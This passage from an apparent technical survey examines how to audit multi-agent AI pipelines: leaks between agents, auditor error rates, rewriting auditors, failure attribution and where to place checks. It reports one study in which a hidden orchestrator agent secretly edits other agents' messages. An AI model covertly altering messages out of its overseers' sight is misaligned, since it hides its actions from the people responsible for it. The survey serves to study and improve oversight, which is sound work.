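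Details can also change as agents repeat them. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked items such as dates of birth and account numbers against the originals, and only 48.5% matched across the eight frameworks, ranging from 25.6% on LangChain to 87.2% on AutoGen. If a message already contains a wrong detail, an auditor that checks the letter against that message won't find the error.

Sometimes the information doesn't arrive at all. On AutoGen, intermediate agents failed to pass it on in 8.5% to 12.2% of cases. This also helped by keeping some secrets from spreading. In one seven-agent arrangement, protected data reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs where at least one added agent was a single step away, but in 2.8% of runs where all the added agents were further away.

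Long conversations raise the same difficulty. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tests whether someone can extract a private fact through a series of harmless-looking questions. The agent in the study keeps the last five exchanges word for word and replaces older ones with a summary. If one reply mentions a prescription for sertraline and a later one mentions psychotherapy, a reader can infer depression. An auditor that reads each reply separately would miss this, and one that reads the shortened history might too. Giving the auditor the whole trace avoids both problems, but the longer text creates others.

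### Sessions with a hidden orchestrator

An orchestrator can also edit agents' messages to each other without the agents knowing. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) ran 365 sessions of five agents, all on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a visible leader, some had no leader, and in the rest a hidden orchestrator edited the agents' messages and redistributed them as policy updates.

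In 180 of the sessions, the agents faced a coercive dilemma that built up to a demand to expel one of them into freezing weather. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification. It contained three planted errors in 125 of those sessions and none in the other 60.

The differences between groups come from the dilemma. Among agents with long ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored about one standard deviation higher than groups with a visible leader on an index Fukui calls dissociation. The index rises with the share of private monologue and the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words. Private monologue made up 43.7% of hidden orchestrators' actions, compared with 11.2% for the workers in the same sessions and 21.5% for visible leaders. In the code reviews, every group with planted errors found at least one, whatever its structure.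 Fukui concludes that evaluations of output can't detect the internal distortion.

The data support a weaker claim. No session produced both results, so the study doesn't show that a group with a high dissociation score also did flawless work. Fukui scored the code reviews by keywords, and all 60 reviews of the error-free specification also contained at least one keyword. The prompt told the hidden orchestrator that the other agents couldn't see its statements directly, which alone might explain why it wrote more in private. Fukui preregistered the study after the dilemma data already existed, and the comparison between orchestrators and workers was exploratory.

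A correct code review doesn't reveal whether a hidden orchestrator edited the messages behind it, so operators have a reason to record who changed a message. The study doesn't show that the dissociation index predicts worse work, so it doesn't justify auditing private monologue for signs of dissociation.

### Failures that need an earlier check

More evidence would let a final auditor catch some of these failures. With the full hospital report, it could find the earlier symptoms and stop the letter. So catching evidence lost in a summary doesn't always require a step audit, as long as the software keeps the original. If the original might not be available later, as with a web page that may change, the check has to happen when the sub-agent returns its result.

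More evidence at the final audit makes no difference to the payment. The insurer has to check the payment order before the software runs it, or hold the order until the letter passes the audit.

Whether the insurer can contain the disclosure of the medical file after a final audit depends on where the file went. A final auditor with the trace could see that the calculation agent had received it, and the insurer could then delete the copies in its logs and memory. But if the calculation agent runs on another company's servers, the data has already left the insurer's systems. Preventing that disclosure requires checking the message before the recipient reads it.

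Checks of this kind can work, but they can also block information an agent needs. El Yagoubi and colleagues built one that removes private fields from messages and memory unless the rules for that channel allow them. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Ogundoyin and Ikram's version also takes the recipient into account. It reduced unauthorized disclosures from 96.7% to 29.3% and preserved 94.1% of the authorized ones. Removing every detected private value did about as well on unauthorized disclosures, at 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of the authorized ones. Nearly all the disclosures that still got through were ones the detector had missed.

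An operator can add such a check only if it can access the messages. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a product that coordinates several models but looks to the user like a single one. An insurer that bought such a product as its claims assistant could still audit every letter, but it would depend on the provider to check the messages between the models.

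## How far can the auditor's verdict be trusted?

An auditor can have all the evidence and still be wrong. In the Lisbon claim, the customer spent €200, the policy has a €50 excess, and the letter correctly promises her €150. Suppose the final auditor misreads the policy as deducting the excess from each of her two receipts, and concludes that the letter should say €100. If the auditor can only flag letters, the mistake wastes a few minutes of a colleague's time, but if it can rewrite them, the customer receives the wrong sum.

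### What the auditor reads

The cheapest auditor to run reads only the answer. It can notice that the sums in a letter don't add up, but it can't tell whether the policy really has a €50 excess. Giving it the sources solves that, as long as they are complete. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditor that compared answers about long conversations with the passages the system had retrieved. In three cases, the auditor replaced a correct answer with a noncommittal one, such as a statement that the passages didn't settle the question.

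The full trace contains more evidence, but the auditor has to find the relevant part. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the auditor examine only the points where agents disagree. Several agents solve the same problem, and software merges their reasoning into a tree. Steps that mean the same thing share a node, so the tree splits wherever the reasoning diverges. At each split, the auditor reads the shared steps before it and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with better support.

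This was compared with a judge that reads everything and with a model that solves the problem again. The accuracy figures below are for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and the token counts are averages across all tasks.

| Method | Correct when the majority was right | Correct when only a minority was right | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | n/a |
| Judge with the full trace | 89.6% | 6.7% | 1,762 |
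| Solving the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 2,046 |
| Auditor with only the disagreements | 97.3% | 65.4% | 973 |

When the majority of agents was wrong, the judge that saw the full trace nearly always agreed with them, even though the trace contained the correct reasoning. Across four benchmarks and four ways of organizing the agents, this judge did about as well as a simple vote, while the auditor that saw only the disagreements averaged 3.2 points better.

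The shorter input may not explain the whole difference, because Yang and colleagues also trained their auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches. They used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on questions with one correct answer. The results on competition problems are less clear. The judge recovered 72.7% of the minority cases there and the trained auditor 81.8%, which would be 8 and 9 problems out of 11.

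The method also needs several agents doing the same task. The insurer's sub-agents each do a different part, so their reasoning has no common branches to compare. The insurer could still limit what the auditor reads by giving it only the return that each statement in the letter relies on.

### Rules, classifiers, judges and recomputation

A fixed rule is ordinary code that can check whether the payment equals the receipts minus the excess and whether the policy was active on the day of travel. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same input. But it covers only what its developers anticipated, and it can measure the wrong thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system with a rule that accepted a quoted clause only if it overlapped by at least half with the passage a human reviewer had marked. Agents often replaced boilerplate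 with an ellipsis, as human reviewers do, and the rule rejected their correct quotations.

A classifier is a model trained on labeled examples to score items. The operator chooses the score that raises an alarm, and a lower threshold catches more bad items but also flags more good ones. Classifiers can do poorly on cases unlike their training examples. Wang and colleagues, whose system for checking messages between agents was described earlier, tested a similar model as a baseline. The system generated three candidates for each step of a math solution, the model scored them, and the system kept the best. This gave the highest average accuracy of any method on the easier benchmarks, but on the harder ones accuracy was slightly lower than that of the same system without the model.

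A judging model is an LLM with instructions for reaching a verdict. It can answer questions that are hard to turn into a rule, such as whether a letter addresses what the customer asked. It can also give scores that are too high. In one of Wahi's examples, a judge gave a software package 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1, because the package never released the memory it used and would eventually crash under load.

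Better instructions didn't fix this. Wahi compared a judge's scores with reference scores for 54 code directories. Four rounds of rewriting the instructions lowered exact agreement from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its explanation before its score, with the same criteria, then raised agreement to 51.9%. Humans had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated to their scores had scored the rest, so these figures partly measure agreement between models. The same judge reached 80% on the 15 directories used to tune it, so operators should test an auditor on cases that weren't used to write its instructions.

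The fourth option is to redo the work independently and compare the results. If the second attempt is right 90% of the time, it will disagree with about 10% of correct answers, so its error rate becomes the false alarm rate. In the GSM8K test, solving the problem again lost 23% of the answers the majority had right. Recomputation works best when the second method is more reliable than the first, as when a calculator checks a language model's total for a set of receipts.

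### Errors that the generator and the auditor share

An auditor that recomputes an answer can't catch an error it repeats. If the policy-terms agent and the auditor run on the same model, both may misread the same clause, and the auditor will pass the letter. Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding auditors. Two auditors that each catch 80% of errors will together miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones.

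Yang and colleagues use a standard formula to show why adding agents helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each of *N* agents is right with probability *p*, and the average correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. The variance of the share that are right is

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*.

With no correlation, the variance shrinks toward zero as *N* grows, and a vote becomes reliable if each agent is right more than half the time. With positive correlation, the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*. By this measure, *N* correlated agents are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* were 0.3, five agents would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and a thousand to about 3.3. The same applies to a panel of auditors.

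Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing branches gives their auditor little to work with when every agent makes the same mistake. They also warn that an auditor may favor the branch with more supporters, even when its evidence is weaker. An operator could reduce that risk by not telling the auditor how many agents support each branch.

In finished software, Parashar and colleagues found that code and its checks shared errors when the same agent wrote both. The checks repeated the code's assumptions and sometimes used its own formula to compute the expected result. A separate reviewer found real bugs, but its review didn't change the outcome of any hidden test.

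Using a different model as the auditor would probably help, but these experiments don't show by how much. Wahi used a single model family throughout, and Wang and colleagues ran their auditor on the same model as the agents it checked. Evidence from outside the models, such as the database record, is a safer remedy because it doesn't depend on how a model reads the policy.

### When most alarms are false

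Even an accurate auditor raises mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 letters and 2% are wrong. An auditor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate gives these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct letters | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms (about 25%) are right. The passes are much more reliable, since only 40 of 9,350 (0.4%) are wrong. But the insurer already knew that 98% of its letters were correct, so a pass only raises the chance that a letter is correct from 98% to 99.6%.

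In general, if *p* is the share of wrong answers, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

On a test set where half the letters are wrong, 94% of the same auditor's alarms would be right. The insurer therefore can't use a high figure from a balanced test to judge how reliable alarms will be in its daily work. For half of the alarms to be right when only 2% of letters are wrong, the insurer would need to cut the false alarm rate to about 1.6% without missing more of the wrong letters.

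False alarms also add up when a pipeline has several audits. If each of *n* independent audits wrongly flags a good item with probability *f*, the chance that a good run gets at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Six audits at 3% each would flag 16.7% of good runs, and auditing all sixteen points in the Lisbon claim at the same rate would flag 38.6%. To flag no more than 5% of good runs, six audits would each need a false alarm rate of about 0.85% or lower.

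Real audits are rarely independent. If the same unusual policy causes false alarms in all six, those alarms fall on the same runs, and the total false-alarm rate could be as low as 3%. But audits that wrongly flag the same good runs may also miss the same bad ones.

### When a rewriting auditor does harm

As in the Lisbon example, a false alarm does more damage if the auditor can rewrite the letter. For a rewriting auditor, let *r* be the chance that it repairs a wrong answer it has flagged, and *b* the chance that it breaks a right answer it has flagged. It fixes a share *pdr* of all answers and breaks a share (1 − *p*)*fb*. It therefore raises accuracy only if

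*pdr* > (1 − *p*)*fb*.

Suppose an auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and repairs half of those it flags. It also flags 10% of right answers and breaks 80% of those. If 20% of the original answers are wrong, the auditor fixes 60 and breaks 64 out of every 1,000. If 30% are wrong, it fixes 90 and breaks 56. It fixes as many as it breaks when about 21% are wrong.

At the insurer's 2% error rate, this auditor would fix 6 letters in every 1,000 and introduce errors into 78. The auditor from the previous example is more accurate, but it would also need to rewrite carefully. If it repaired half of the 160 wrong letters it flagged, it could introduce errors into at most 80 of the 490 correct letters it flagged, or 16%, without adding more errors than it fixed. The inequality gives a repair and a new error equal weight, so an operator should weight them differently if an overpayment is worse than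 a delay, for example.

Parashar and colleagues tested several rewriting auditors. Their program searches for ways to improve existing agent software, tries each change on a few long tasks and keeps those that help. It tried auditors of finished answers on two memory benchmarks. In AMA-Bench, the system answers questions about a long record of an agent using tools, and in LoCoMo, about long conversations.

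On AMA-Bench, one auditor compared every finished answer with the raw record and was instructed to follow the record where the two disagreed. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, correcting 5, making 9 wrong, and leaving the other 68 as right or wrong as before. On LoCoMo, an auditor that checked every answer changed 22, improving 2 and making 6 worse. The program did not keep either auditor.

On AMA-Bench, the rewriting auditor fixed only about 6% of the wrong drafts and broke about 25% of the right ones. At those rates, rewriting helps only if more than about 80% of the drafts are wrong. About 70% were wrong, so the auditor lowered accuracy. This is surprising because having that many wrong drafts should favor an auditor that rewrites.

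A more cautious version did better. It checked only answers to questions about counts and states, and kept the draft unless the record contradicted it. It changed 12 answers, fixing 6 and breaking 4. The researchers dropped it because their final design moved the check elsewhere, not because it had failed.

These counts are small. If a changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would happen about 42% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 6 to 2 about 29% of the time. For the combined split of 15 to 7, the figure is about 13%. Scores across whole LoCoMo runs point the other way, with 0.822 for a version with two answer auditors and 0.803 for the version the researchers kept. They argue that other differences between runs affect this comparison, and that a fairer test is to answer the same question from the same evidence with and without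 the auditor.

The checks that the program kept run earlier in the pipeline. On AMA-Bench, one check compares each note with its source when the system saves the note. It flagged and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. On LoCoMo, a judge checks claims when the system merges evidence from several sub-questions. That version scored 79.6% in development, compared with 76.3% to 77.0% for versions that checked every answer or none. The versions also differed in how often they split questions, so the placement of the check may not explain the gap.

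In later tests with a newer model, turning these checks off lowered accuracy on LoCoMo from 75.1% to 73.2%. The early checks seem useful, but the researchers didn't retest the rejected auditors with that model. The LoCoMo check also runs on only 12% to 13% of questions and edits claims in 4% to 5%. It therefore has fewer chances to break a correct answer, which may explain its advantage as much as its early placement does.

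Both benchmarks test memory systems, which differ from a typical pipeline with an orchestrator and specialist sub-agents. The results are a good reason to measure how many responses an auditor fixes and how many it breaks before letting it rewrite every response. They don't show that final audits usually do harm, and they provide little evidence about auditors that only flag problems.

### Explicit criteria or a second look

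An auditor can also return the work to its author with reasons, so the quality of those reasons matters. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of producing them. In self-revision, each agent reviews and revises its own output. In their method, a separate auditor supplies the reasons, using criteria drawn from the system's past failures. The researchers needed known answers to identify the failed runs, but the auditor doesn't need them to check a new message.

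The table shows results for a system in which a model chooses the next agent at each turn. In the second row, the specific criteria are replaced with a single criterion, overall logical correctness. The accuracy column is the paper's average over nine math benchmarks. The third column is recalculated from the paper's percentages and benchmark sizes.

| Method | Change in average accuracy | Net problems gained, of 3,048 | Tokens compared with no audit |
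|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | −1.97 points | +19 | 2.76× |
| One general criterion | +1.49 points | +11 | 2.12× |
| Criteria from past failures | +2.83 points | +45 | 2.63× |

Explicit criteria did better than self-revision on both measures and used slightly fewer tokens. The auditor accounted for 50.8% of the tokens in that system. It is less certain whether self-revision did harm, because the average gives a set of 30 problems the same weight as a set of 1,319. Self-revision lost 12 problems on four small, hard sets but gained 34 on two larger ones. In a second system, where the agents work in a fixed order, self-revision made almost no difference (+0.13 points), while the criteria from past failures added 1.59 points.

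An operator can also tolerate some false alarms by not requiring a message to meet every criterion. On the math problems, the method passes a message if it meets at least 60% of up to five criteria. Requiring all of them reduced average accuracy from 53.7% to 52.3%, which the researchers attribute to occasional false alarms. If each of five criteria independently failed a good message 3% of the time, about 14% of good messages would fail at least one criterion, but fewer than 0.1% would fail three or more. Lowering the threshold to 40% also reduced accuracy, because more bad messages passed.

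These tests covered messages between agents solving math and coding problems, not finished responses. For a final letter, the insurer could collect criteria from past complaints, but some criteria are too important to average with the rest. A letter that meets four of five criteria but promises money under a lapsed policy should fail.

### Letting fixed checks overrule the judge

For such cases, Wahi proposes that anything a fixed check rejects should stay rejected, even if the judging model approves it. A check that compares two dates gives the same result however persuasive the letter is.

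The proposal comes from systems that improve an agent's instructions automatically. One model suggests a change, fixed checks screen it for problems such as instructions to read files, and a judging model then reviews it. If the change passes both, the software applies it, reruns the test cases and reverses it if the results get worse. Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds across ten test suites.

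This record is weaker support for fixed rules than the total of 13 makes it seem. Six of the 13 were changes that had passed both the fixed checks and the judge. Rerunning the test cases exposed them, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. An operator can't test a live letter this way, because nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. Another of the 13 replaced the scoring criteria with a placeholder, and Wahi says elsewhere in the paper that only a human review caught it. Most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases.

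The order of authority still makes sense when a rule has almost no false alarms. Suppose the insurer adds rules that catch 30% of wrong letters and never flag a correct one. If the rules' misses are independent of the judge's, the combined detection rate rises from 80% to 86%, and 28 wrong letters get through instead of 40. The 490 false alarms stay the same. A crude rule such as the one for quoted clauses would be a poor choice, because nobody could overrule its mistakes.

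Passing the rules should not count as approval. The rules can confirm that the policy was active and the sum is correct, but the judge still has to decide whether the letter answers the customer's question.

The agents' instructions also need to include the rules that the checks enforce. Two of Wahi's 13 rejections happened because the model's instructions allowed it to add up to three examples at a time, while the fixed check allowed only one. If the insurer lowers its payment limit in the check but not in the calculation agent's instructions, the agent will keep placing orders that the check will refuse.

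## Which steps in a pipeline most need a check?

An operator that can pay for only a few step audits should put them where errors are common and where errors are likely to spoil the response, which can be different steps. The insurer's customer-records agent might often return an outdated phone number without affecting any letters, while the orchestrator might rarely make a mistake in the merge but ruin the letter whenever it does.

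### Where failures arise

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. The latest version draws on 1,642 traces and has 14 types of failure in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification and termination. The last category includes ending a task too early (6.2% of recorded failures), checking too little or not at all (8.2%) and checking incorrectly (9.1%), which add up to 23.5%. In an earlier breakdown, quoted in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), design accounts for about 42% of failures and misalignment for about 37%, which leaves about 21% for verification and termination.

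A check was missing, incomplete or wrong in about 17% of the recorded failures. Better checks might prevent more than that, because a check can also catch errors that the taxonomy lists under design or misalignment. When the researchers added a check against the overall objective to ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, task success rose by 15.6%.

A check only helps if the pipeline acts on its result. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which covers teams whose agents each keep private information, lists "detection without consequence" as one of four verification failures. If the orchestrator ignores a sub-agent's warning, a second warning may not help.

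These taxonomies sort failures by kind, but an operator also needs to know where in the pipeline they start. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the responsible component and step. Roughly half or more of the failures came from components that deal with the outside world, for example by browsing websites or editing code. Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29%. In the two systems with a fixed design, failures clustered in the early steps, where the system plans and assigns work. In the third, which assembles a new team for each task, they were spread across the run.

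The pattern is different when several agents answer the same question and then read each other's replies. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,211 failed runs of this kind and found that failures to recover from an error or to reach a sound joint decision outweighed isolated first-round mistakes. This is a reason to check the step where such a system settles on an answer.

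### Finding the guilty step after a failed audit

When a final audit rejects a letter, the insurer could save money by rerunning only the part that went wrong. To do that, it has to find the *decisive step*, the step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this step from the one where the failure becomes visible. For example, if the policy-terms agent returns the wrong excess, the mistake may not show until the letter.

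*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentLocate, a method for finding the decisive step. A judging model reads the trace of a failed run and names an agent and a step. Three evaluators with differently worded instructions review the same trace, and each gives its own prediction and a confidence level. AgentLocate picks the prediction with the highest total confidence. The researchers then train the judge on these results, and the trained judge works alone on new failures.

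The table compares its results from a small model (Qwen-7B) with those of Chen and colleagues, who tested how much of the trace such methods need.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Xia and colleagues, short traces (about 9 steps) | 69.0% | 38.1% |
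| Xia and colleagues, long traces (about 54 steps) | 62.5% | 16.7% |

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues supplied the correct answer to each task, which an insurer wouldn't have. Without it, accuracy with the full trace fell to 59.1% for identifying the right agent and 26.1% for the right step. Xia and colleagues withheld the correct answers, but their percentages imply only 42 short test cases and 24 long ones. Their results also vary a lot with small changes to the method. On short traces, accuracy in identifying the right agent fell from 69% with three evaluators to 52% with five, then rose to 67% with seven. On long traces, the judge found the right step in 4 of 24 cases when it read everything at once and in 9 when it read one step at a time.

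AgentLocate still improves on an earlier method, which found the right step 19.0% of the time on the same short traces with the same model. But even the best result in the table is wrong about the step in more than 60% of cases.

Xia and colleagues found that localization methods often wrongly attribute failures to agents that verify or retrieve information late in the run, because earlier errors first become visible there. Chen and colleagues similarly found that localization in Magentic-One, one of the two systems with a fixed design, was right for 52% of failures that began in the last third of the run but only 8% of those that began in the first third. Most of Magentic-One's failures start early, so localization is least accurate for the failures the insurer would most often need to trace.

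Researchers also disagree about which step to blame for a failure. Suppose the policy-terms agent returns the wrong excess and an auditor misses it. Xia and colleagues would blame the policy-terms agent, because they look for the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would blame the auditor, because the run could still recover until the auditor missed the error. An operator using the first definition has reason to add checks near the source, while an operator using the second has reason to improve its existing checks. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judging models identical inputs and found that they can disagree even when the definition is fixed.

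Finding the step that caused a failure is at least getting faster. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores each step without generating text, which takes 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model. For now, though, an insurer whose final audit fails would do better to restart from the last output that passed a check than from the step a model identifies as the cause.

### Planting faults to see which ones matter

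Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, avoid the problem of finding the guilty step by planting the error themselves. Their system, Sherlock, treats a pipeline as a graph in which each step is a node and each link passes one step's output to another. It measures a step's *vulnerability* as follows:

1. Run the pipeline normally and record the final result. The researchers turn off the model's random sampling, so that any change in the result comes from the fault.
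2. Plant a fault in one step.
3. Rerun the later steps.
4. Measure how much the accuracy of the final result changes.
5. Repeat with other faults and average the changes.

The vulnerability of step *n* is the expected value of Δ(*y*, *y′*) over the faults, where *y* is the normal result, *y′* is the result after a fault, and Δ is the change in accuracy.

Sherlock plants three kinds of fault. Ro and colleagues took the fault frequencies from the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues, removed failures of verification and control flow (such as repeated steps), and rescaled the remaining frequencies.

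| Fault | How Sherlock plants it | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands its task or role | Change its instructions | 28.63% |
| The agent lacks earlier information | Remove some or all of the history it receives | 18.68% |
| The agent makes an error in its work | Replace its output with a faulty one | 52.69% |

Suppose these faults in the policy-terms agent lower the share of correct letters by 20, 10 and 60 percentage points respectively. The agent's vulnerability is then 0.2863 × 20 + 0.1868 × 10 + 0.5269 × 60, or about 39 points.

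Ro and colleagues ran this test on more than 100 graphs and collected over 15,000 traces from instruction-following, math and coding tasks. The last step was the most vulnerable, followed by the first. Steps in between mattered less because later steps could often correct their errors. Steps that combine many inputs were more vulnerable than those that combine few, but the number of later steps that use a step's output made little or no difference.

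The result for the last step is partly built into the method. If Sherlock replaces the last step's output with a faulty one, the final result is faulty by definition, and this kind of fault makes up more than half of the total. The finding about inputs may overlap with this result, since the researchers required every pipeline to end in a single step, which often has to combine several inputs. The result for the first step is more informative, and it fits the early planning failures that Chen and colleagues found.

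### Three checks for the claims assistant

The placement rule follows from these findings. With a budget of *k* checks, Sherlock checks the last step, then the first, then the remaining steps in order of how many inputs they have.

The table shows the rule applied to the Lisbon claim, assuming that the letter-writing agent works from the policy rule, the sum and the orchestrator's instruction.

| Step | Inputs from earlier steps | Priority |
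|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator merges the results | 3 (draft, sum, policy clause) | 1 |
| Orchestrator splits the request | 0 | 2 |
| Letter-writing agent drafts the explanation | 3 (instruction, policy rule, sum) | 3 |
| Policy-terms agent finds the rule | 2 (instruction, customer record) | 4 (tie) |
| Calculation agent works out and orders the payment | 2 (instruction with receipts, policy rule) | 4 (tie) |
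| Customer-records agent finds the policy | 1 (instruction) | 6 |

If it could check only three steps, the insurer would check the merge, the delegations and the draft. The check of the merged letter is the final audit, so an insurer that audits every response already does the check that comes first under the rule.

The payment order gets no check, although it is the only step in the table that the insurer can't undo. Sherlock measures damage to the final answer, and a payment to the wrong account can leave the letter unchanged. The insurer should therefore use one of its three checks on the payment order.

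The rule also leaves out how often each step goes wrong, because vulnerability measures the damage once a fault has happened. If the policy-terms agent errs in 3% of claims and 39% of those errors spoil the letter, it causes about 12 bad letters per 1,000 claims. If the merge errs in 1% of claims and 90% of those errors spoil the letter, it causes 9. With these rates, the policy-terms agent needs a check more than the merge, even though it is much less vulnerable. The insurer could estimate the error rates by having people review a sample of each agent's returns.

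### Choosing the auditor

Once Sherlock has chosen the steps to check, it picks an auditor for each. The model can criticize and revise its own output, or a larger model can supply the criticism. The system can also generate several answers and take the majority, have a judge compare answers from different models, or let several models debate before a judge decides. One such check can cost up to 53.2 times as much as the unchecked step and take up to 28.9 times as long.

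Ro and colleagues score each auditor as

*U* = *P* − *λC*,

where *P* is the accuracy it adds, *C* is its extra cost, and *λ* sets how much the operator cares about cost. Suppose one auditor adds 6 points of accuracy at a cost of 2 units, and another adds 8 points at a cost of 10. If *λ* is 0.5, the cheaper auditor wins by 5 to 3. If *λ* is 0.1, the more expensive one wins by 7 to 5.8. A small trained model reads the step's instructions and predicts which auditor will score highest. It works from the instructions because the best auditor varies from task to task, even among tasks of the same type.

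### Running ahead of the check

A pipeline normally waits for a check to finish. With *speculative execution*, Sherlock starts the next steps on the unchecked output while the check runs in the background. If the auditor changes the output, Sherlock rolls back and reruns those steps with the new version; otherwise, it keeps the work.

Running later steps before a check finishes works well when auditors rarely change anything. In most of the instruction-following, coding and math tests, the output after a check matched the original more than 60% of the time. For some auditors of tool-use tasks, the figure was 10% to 13%. If *m* is this match rate, the expected waste is (1 − *m*) times the cost of the steps that ran ahead, including their own checks. For steps that cost 2 cents, it is 0.4 cents when *m* is 80% and 1.8 cents when *m* is 10%. Sherlock limits the waste by running only the steps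 that fit within the time the check takes, and the operator can set a spending limit.

An auditor may only reword an answer, so not every change requires a rollback. For instruction-following and tool-use tasks, Sherlock compares the two versions with ROUGE-L, a score based on the words they share in the same order, and keeps the later work if the score is high enough. ROUGE-L couldn't tell whether two answers were equivalent in math and coding, so Sherlock always rolls back after a change in those tasks.

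An insurer should do the same for anything that states an amount of money, and should never send the payment order before a check. If an auditor changes €1,400 to €140 in a 100-word letter, the two versions still share 99% of their words and would probably count as equivalent under a word-overlap score.

### Accuracy, time and cost

Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over the same pipelines without checks. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of AFlow, a method that searches for good pipelines by trial and error. To test placement separately, Ro and colleagues gave every method the same budget and the same way of choosing auditors. Sherlock's placement rule did better than both random and evenly spaced checks. Some of that advantage may come from always checking the last step, which random placement can miss.

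The researchers compared running times with and without speculative execution. The table shows the average reduction in the time until the last step finishes and in the time until all checks finish.

| Benchmark | Last step finishes | All checks finish |
|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (instruction-following) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA (math) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

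The abstract's "up to 48.7%" is the largest saving in the last column. That column is the relevant one for an insurer that won't send a letter until the checks are done, but the savings on the other two benchmarks were much smaller. Speculative execution also can't shorten the final audit, because there are no later steps to run while it finishes.

Two of these three benchmarks were also among the three that the researchers used to derive the placement rule, so the evaluation is weaker evidence of how the rule works on new kinds of tasks. The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, so the checks would have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that they could make wrong.

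### Does a vulnerable step need an auditor?

Sherlock's score shows how much damage an error at a given step does, but not whether an auditor there would correct more errors than it introduces.

The earlier formula for rewriting auditors makes the gap clear. Such an auditor repairs a share *pdr* of all outputs and breaks a share (1 − *p*)*fb*. If *V* is the step's vulnerability, and the errors an auditor introduces do as much damage as the ones it repairs, the auditor changes the share of correct responses by

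*V* × (*pdr* − (1 − *p*)*fb*).

The vulnerability multiplies the whole expression, so it affects the size of the result but not whether the auditor helps. The careless auditor described earlier, which repairs 6 outputs in every 1,000 and breaks 78 when 2% are wrong, would spoil a net 29 or so letters per 1,000 at a step with a vulnerability of 40%, and about 65 at a step with a vulnerability of 90%. Following the placement rule would therefore make this auditor more harmful, because it would put the auditor at the more vulnerable step.

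Parashar and colleagues' auditor, which corrected 5 answers and broke 9, sat at the finished answer, exactly where Sherlock puts its first check.

Ro and colleagues report a similar problem in their tests of majority answers. A model either wrote a new answer based on several attempts or selected the attempt closest to the majority. The table shows accuracy when the same general-purpose model did both.

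| Task set | No check | New answer written | Existing answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a text) | 59.0% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 74.5% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| GTA (tool use) | 65.8% | 50.4% | 67.7% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 60.8% | 65.9% | 69.5% |
| MBPP (coding) | 44.5% | 52.0% | 57.4% |

Writing a new answer lowered accuracy on three of the five sets, while selecting an existing one raised it on all five. Both methods started from the same kind of evidence, so the harm seems to come from writing a new answer.

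An operator could test an auditor directly by extending Sherlock's experiment. The insurer, for example, would take past claims with known correct outcomes, plant faults at one step, and run each claim with and without the auditor, then repeat the runs without planted faults. It would count how many wrong letters the auditor prevents when there are faults and how many it causes when there are none. Since most real claims contain no fault, the insurer should weight the two results by how often that step goes wrong in practice.

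## How can a limited number of audits be spread over a running pipeline?

Sherlock's placement rule gives the same audit points to every pipeline with the same structure. If agents exchange messages over several rounds, a fixed choice would leave the same agents unaudited in every round. *BRA-Audit* chooses new audit points before each round. It favors agents that have gone a long time without an audit and work that many later steps depend on.

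### From a graph to a schedule

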